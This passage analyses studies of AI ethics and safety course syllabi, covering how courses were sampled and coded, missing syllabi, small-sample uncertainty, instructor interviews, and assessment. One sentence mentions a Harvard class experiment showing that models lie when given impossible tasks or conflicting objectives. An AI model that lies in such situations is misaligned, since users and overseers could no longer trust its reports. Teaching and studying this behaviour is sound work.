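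Tan and colleagues define AI safety education as learning to recognise common failures, plan simple tests for them and propose remedies. They distinguish this from AI ethics, which they see as concerned with values, norms and effects on society. But the present-day risks they list include bias and unfairness, the most common topic in the AI ethics courses that Garrett and colleagues studied. Researchers who counted bias as safety would therefore find safety in nearly every AI ethics course, but might find very little in parts of Tan and colleagues' safety course if they counted only loss of control. They would need to report AI safety and catastrophic risk separately.

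They would also need a way to code skills. For the final project, each group of students outlined a risk, identified who might be harmed, chose ways to test for it and set criteria for success. Fiesler and her co-authors coded outcomes for critique and for creating solutions, but planning a test doesn't quite fit either. At Harvard, the session on scheming included an experiment showing how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead a model to lie. Coding by topic alone would put this experiment in the same category as a lecture on *Superintelligence*.

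### Whether the low counts show neglect

The counts may mean that AI ethics teachers neglect catastrophic risk. The best evidence is that at least 15 of the recent courses in Hooper's sample had nothing under Beyond the Horizon. Hooper's categories would not show whether some of these courses covered the subject as a present-day problem, for example by discussing how companies test new models. Anyone who thinks AI has even a modest chance of causing a catastrophe would probably want every AI ethics student to spend at least one class on it, because many of these students will go into law, management or government and may never take a technical course on AI safety.

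Teachers also have good reasons to put present harms first, which may explain the low count for catastrophic risk. A course has perhaps 12 topics, so each class on superintelligence replaces one on another subject. Students discussing COMPAS can examine data about real defendants, whereas discussions of superintelligence have usually relied on thought experiments. Graduates are also more likely to work on a hiring tool or a credit score than on the most advanced models.

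This defence is weaker now than it was in 2019, because students can test some of the relevant behaviour themselves, as the Harvard experiment shows. It also depends on how teachers weigh a large but uncertain harm against smaller ones that are already happening, which is a judgement that counting syllabi can't settle.

Some ideas apply to both present-day harms and catastrophic risks. Weuts and colleagues point out that an AI system follows the instructions it is given, which may not match what people wanted. A hiring tool trained to pick people like past employees may therefore reject good applicants, and a much more powerful system could do far more damage in the same way. A teacher could cover both cases in one class, though someone coding the syllabus would probably record the topic as bias.

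Another explanation for the low counts is that universities teach safety in other courses. Several examples from 2025 support this:

- UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) ran for a full term and included practical work on training models.
- Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) was a five-day course on alignment methods, the monitoring of models and related subjects.
- UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 692PA* (2025) was a weekly one-hour seminar on AI safety, privacy and security.
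- MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2025) had sessions on transformative AI, nuclear game theory and climate change.

None of these courses has "ethics" in its title, so Hooper's searches for "AI ethics course" and similar phrases could easily have missed them. The MIT course would be hard to find even by searching for AI safety courses, since only one of its sessions was about AI.

Courses like these can help explain low counts in recent studies, but they are weak evidence about the period before 2020, when the courses Garrett and colleagues studied ran. They also don't show that the same students learn both subjects. The UMass Amherst seminar was open only to graduate students in computer science. Harvard's course required experience with proofs, probability and Python programming, and according to *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), students had to complete a homework assignment to apply.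 Harvard's official evaluation (2025) lists an audience of 65. A philosophy student whose AI ethics course left out catastrophic risk would have had little chance of studying it in these courses.

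## Selection, coding and the gap between syllabus and classroom

A low count for a topic such as AI safety can result from which courses the researchers found, how they coded the syllabi, or differences between a syllabus and what is taught in class. Most of the syllabus studies share these problems, but some of their results are much more reliable than others.

### Teachers who list their own courses

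In Civic Tech Field Guide's *I started a Google spreadsheet to track links to tech ethics syllabi*, Fiesler recalls starting the crowd-sourced list with only her own ethics and policy class and letting anyone edit it so that she wouldn't delay additions. She wanted to show "that these classes are out there", not to measure anything. A few dozen real courses are enough to show that such classes exist, but a list of volunteered courses is a poor way to find out what a typical course contains.

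Javed and colleagues think the list probably underrepresents teachers outside science and engineering, because science and engineering teachers were the most likely to come across it and feel entitled to add to it. Law teachers may regard law and ethics as separate subjects, and their course titles seldom use the AI terms that a search would pick up. This is a guess, since nobody asked the teachers, but it would help explain why only five of the 166 courses came from law departments. If it is right, the studies understate how much AI law is taught.

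Collecting more syllabi in the same way doesn't correct selection bias. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI ethics courses, or 20%, have a class on the future of AI. If 10% of the teachers of those courses add them to a list, compared with 5% of other teachers, the list has 20 courses with the topic and 40 without it, so researchers find the topic in 33% of the listed courses. If publicity doubled both rates, the list would have 40 courses with the topic and 80 without it, and the share would still be 33%.

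Nobody has measured how large such differences are for the real list. Garrett and colleagues warn that the list probably has too many teachers who are active on social media. Those teachers may also be more inclined to discuss social media in class, which could partly explain why Facebook came up so often in the reading lists. The courses that Javed and colleagues added from web searches offer only a limited check. The searches focused on regions that were underrepresented in the list, so any difference between the two groups of courses could be a difference between countries.

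### Several studies of one list

The samples in Fiesler et al., Garrett et al., Raji et al. and Javed et al. overlap, so when the four studies agree, their agreement doesn't amount to four independent confirmations.

Fiesler and her co-authors counted 67 of 202 courses in computer science departments, and Raji and colleagues counted 83 of 254. Both shares are 33%. But if the first 202 courses were all still on the list for the second count, Raji and colleagues added only 52 new ones, 16 of them in computer science, and most of the agreement would come from counting the same courses twice.

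Garrett, Beard and Fiesler wrote both 2020 studies, so they probably applied similar ideas in both about what counts as bias or privacy.

Overlapping samples could help check the coding. If two teams separately coded the same syllabi and got the same counts, that would show that the results don't depend much on who did the coding. The four studies can't provide this check because their categories differ. For conclusions about courses in general, agreement between collections from different sources is better evidence. For instance, privacy was common both in the technology ethics syllabi and in the Indian courses that Mittal and colleagues found through university websites.

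### Courses without a readable syllabus

Raji and colleagues reported that only one course explicitly mentioned differences in method between disciplines. They could read 84 syllabi, which left 170 of the 254 courses unread. The true number of courses with this feature depends on what those 170 contained:

| Assumption about the 170 unread courses | Courses with the feature | Share of 254 |
|---|---|---|
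| None has it | 1 | 0.4% |
| It is as common as in the 84 syllabi | 3 | 1.2% |
| It is ten times as common | 21 | 8% |
| All have it | 171 | 67% |

Based on the documents alone, the share of all courses that mention differences in method could be anywhere from 0.4% to 67%. The top of that range is far-fetched, because every unread course would have to mention them when 83 of the 84 readable ones did not. Even for a quarter of all courses to mention them, such mentions would have to be about 31 times as common in the unread courses as in the readable ones. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that few courses mention differences in method, but not that only one does.

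The unread courses seem to differ somewhat from the others. Raji and colleagues could read syllabi for 58 of the 151 undergraduate courses (38%) but only 26 of the 92 graduate courses (28%). Graduate seminars seem more likely to discuss method, so the true share is probably a little above 1.2%. The 84 syllabi came from 54 of the 132 universities on the list.

Research teams can differ on which syllabi they count as missing. Working from nearly the same list, Javed and colleagues found 123 usable syllabi, at least 39 more than Raji and colleagues could read, even after discarding courses unrelated to AI. Raji and colleagues may have required fuller documents, or some links may have worked for only one team. Both teams published details of their courses, so another researcher could compare them. Many other syllabi are unavailable to anyone outside the university because teachers post them in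 password-protected systems such as Canvas and Blackboard.

### What 31 syllabi can show

Small samples would make the results uncertain even if researchers had chosen the courses at random. Garrett and colleagues found the topic "future of AI" in 8 of 31 courses (26%). If those courses were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 43%.

The table gives the same calculation for some other results. The last row is from Fiesler and her co-authors' larger collection.

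| Topic | Syllabi | Share | 95% interval if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 27 of 31 | 87% | 71% to 95% |
| Privacy | 10 of 31 | 32% | 19% to 50% |
| Future of AI | 8 of 31 | 26% | 14% to 43% |
| Law and policy | 66 of 115 | 57% | 48% to 66% |

Bias was so much more common than the future of AI that chance is not a plausible explanation. The gap between privacy and the future of AI was only two syllabi, which could easily be due to chance.

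Halving the width of the intervals takes about four times as many syllabi, so a team would need roughly 120 AI ethics courses to estimate the share that cover the future of AI to within about seven percentage points. The intervals also allow only for chance. These samples weren't random, so the real uncertainty is greater and can't be calculated from the syllabi alone.

### How coding rules change the results

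The number of categories affects how varied the courses look. Fiesler and her co-authors used 15 topics, while Javed and colleagues used five for course content. Javed and colleagues suggest that two of the 15, professional ethics and "civic responsibility and misinformation", could correspond to their single topic of Responsibility. A course on codes of conduct and a course on fake news would therefore share no topic under Fiesler's scheme but might both be coded as Responsibility under Javed's.

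The breadth of a category can matter even more. In their 2025 literature review, *AI ethics education*, Wiese, Patil and colleagues coded 25 papers on teaching AI ethics. The most common topic was "risk or safety", ahead of bias and privacy, yet the syllabus studies recorded little that they called safety. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition, because Wiese and colleagues' category, which they describe as a "broad catch-all", covers any potential for AI to cause harm or danger.

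They also let one paper have several codes, and often coded risk alongside privacy, bias or misinformation. Suppose two papers are on privacy, two are on bias and one is on misinformation. If all five describe harm, risk comes first under these rules, with a count of five. Fiesler and her co-authors allowed only one category per topic. A coder following their rule would probably file each paper under its specific harm and count none under risk, though both results would be accurate.

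It's hard to judge how consistently the researchers applied their categories, because few of them published a figure for agreement:

| Study | Who did the coding | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Garrett and colleagues | Two researchers, who settled differences by discussion | None |
| Raji and colleagues | Apparently one researcher | None |
| Hooper | One researcher, with a second reviewing the codes | At least 70% |
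| Wiese and colleagues | Three researchers, who compared their codes each week | None |

Wiese and colleagues had the strongest procedure of the four, because all three researchers coded every paper before comparing results. These comparisons allowed them to calculate agreement for each topic, and they say they used such calculations internally. Publishing the figures would have helped readers tell a rare topic from one that coders often overlooked.

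The comparisons did improve the codebook. Wiese and colleagues planned a set of codes for normative frameworks (general theories of how people should act) but dropped it because they couldn't apply it reliably. This was sensible, but it means a subject can be missing from the results because it was hard to code.

### What instructors describe in interviews

Javed and colleagues acknowledge that syllabi may not accurately reflect what happens in class, but consider them the best option for a large study. That seems reasonable, since observing 166 courses would be impractical. Interviews with a few instructors can at least show what kinds of teaching a syllabus leaves out.

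Zhang and colleagues call their 14 interviewees instructors, but eight were teaching assistants, seven of them undergraduates. Four were postdoctoral fellows and two were faculty members. The interviewees had worked on ten AI courses at three private American universities, each with fewer than 8,000 undergraduates.

Their accounts support several findings from the syllabi. Ethics got little time, and one interviewee had about ten minutes a week for it in lab sessions. Many interviewees chose material from news articles, book chapters or their own interests, a process one called "very vibe-based". One teaching assistant with a background in linguistics, for example, built a discussion of machine translation around the communities that speak less widely used languages. Choosing material this way is consistent with the many news stories Garrett and colleagues found in reading lists, and helps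 explain why courses share so few books.

The interviewees also described teaching that someone coding syllabi could easily miss. In some discussion sections, students argued from the point of view of people affected by an AI system, such as artists whose work it had copied. In another class, students wrote their own version of Uber's algorithm and justified it by its effects on drivers, customers and the company. A schedule might list the first class only as "generative models" and the second only as "ethics", without mentioning either activity.

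Zhang and colleagues chose the three universities because ethics teaching was established across their computing courses, but none of them required computer science students to take a standalone ethics course. A count of required ethics courses, such as the one by Weichert and colleagues, would miss all of this teaching.

A syllabus can also make a course look more thorough than it is. In one class, about 200 students each attended two discussion sections and wrote two reflections per section. The two instructors didn't have time to read all of the roughly 800 reflections closely. Someone coding that syllabus would see regular written work on ethics and might reasonably conclude that students got feedback on it.

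These interviews can't show how often syllabi overstate or understate the ethics taught in class. The researchers contacted instructors at three universities that took ethics seriously, and those who agreed to talk were probably among the more committed. Ethics teaching that isn't listed on the syllabus may be much rarer elsewhere.

### Surveys of instructors and universities

Researchers can reach more teachers with surveys than with interviews, and can ask them all the same question. In Barkhuff and colleagues' survey, teachers reported covering research ethics far more often than the syllabi suggest, which is the clearest sign that syllabi omit something. Surveys can also measure attitudes that syllabi cannot show, such as confidence in teaching ethics, which Smith and colleagues asked about.

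However, teachers who care about ethics are more likely to answer such surveys, just as they are more likely to add their courses to the list. A survey and a syllabus study can therefore agree because both overstate how much teachers cover ethics.

Surveys of whole universities can have even more missing data than Raji and colleagues had. The AI Index, a yearly report on AI from Stanford University, sent a survey to 73 universities, and 18 answered. Suppose nine of the 18 had said they offered an AI ethics course. The true number among all 73 could then be anywhere from 9 (12%), if none of the other 55 offered one, to 64 (88%), if all of them did. A university with nothing to report has little reason to fill in the form, so the true share would probably be below the 50% found among those that answered.

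### What published accounts of teaching add

Wiese and colleagues reviewed published research rather than syllabi, and bias and privacy were their second and third most common topics, much as one would expect from the syllabus studies. But the review is only a partly independent check on those studies, because its 25 papers include the ones by Garrett and colleagues and by Javed and colleagues.

Only ten of the 25 papers concerned university students. Two of those were syllabus reviews, surveys or interviews, and the other eight described particular courses or workshops. Eleven papers covered schools, where teachers have good reason to choose simpler topics.

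The review is more useful on teaching methods, which syllabi often describe poorly. Hands-on activities were the most common method, followed by discussion. Many teachers used case studies or group projects, and few used exams. Wiese and colleagues warn that published papers probably favour novel methods, since researchers seldom write about ordinary lectures. The review therefore shows what enthusiastic teachers try, which may not be how most AI ethics students learn.

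Most of the technology ethics syllabi stated what students should be able to do by the end of the course, but only three of the 25 papers gave explicit learning objectives.

### Why syllabi do not show what students learn

A syllabus that lists critique as an outcome shows only what the teacher or the university wanted students to be able to do. Someone has to test the students to find out whether they can do it, because even a complete recording of every class wouldn't show what they had learned.

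Teaching methods also don't always seem to suit a course's aims. Javed and colleagues compared the words used for learning aims and teaching methods in the syllabi they studied. Courses with a lot of material on applications often relied on lectures and group discussions, which give students little practice in applying anything. The comparison used word counts, so it is weak evidence about any particular course, but it shows why a stated aim can't be treated as a result.

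Published accounts of teaching don't fill this gap very well. According to Wiese and colleagues, a fifth of the 25 papers described no assessment, and others used assessment mainly to study whether the teaching had worked, with little feedback for the students. One group of students scored higher on an AI literacy test after three months of writing stories about AI than at the start, but Wiese and colleagues point out that some improvement is to be expected over such a long period.

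A comparison group would help separate the effect of the course from other influences. Suppose students' average score rises from 50 to 60 during an AI ethics course, while similar students who don't take it go from 50 to 58, perhaps because AI is often in the news. The course then accounts for about 2 of the 10 points.

Teachers would first have to agree on what to test. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees was impressed by a student who saw that Uber's business model, which the question hadn't mentioned, shaped how its algorithm treated drivers. Another said that people disagree about whether they are teaching good reasoning or trying to give students the right values. A student who argued skilfully for a conclusion the teacher found appalling would pass a test of reasoning but fail a test of values.

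Good reasoning in class may not lead to good conduct at work. Wiese and colleagues cite three experiments, published in 2011, in which people who were prompted to deliberate behaved less ethically than others. A short laboratory prompt is very different from a term of teaching, so this is weak evidence that ethics courses do harm. But it is a reason to measure conduct directly, for example by checking whether graduates who build a hiring tool test it for bias when nobody has asked them to.
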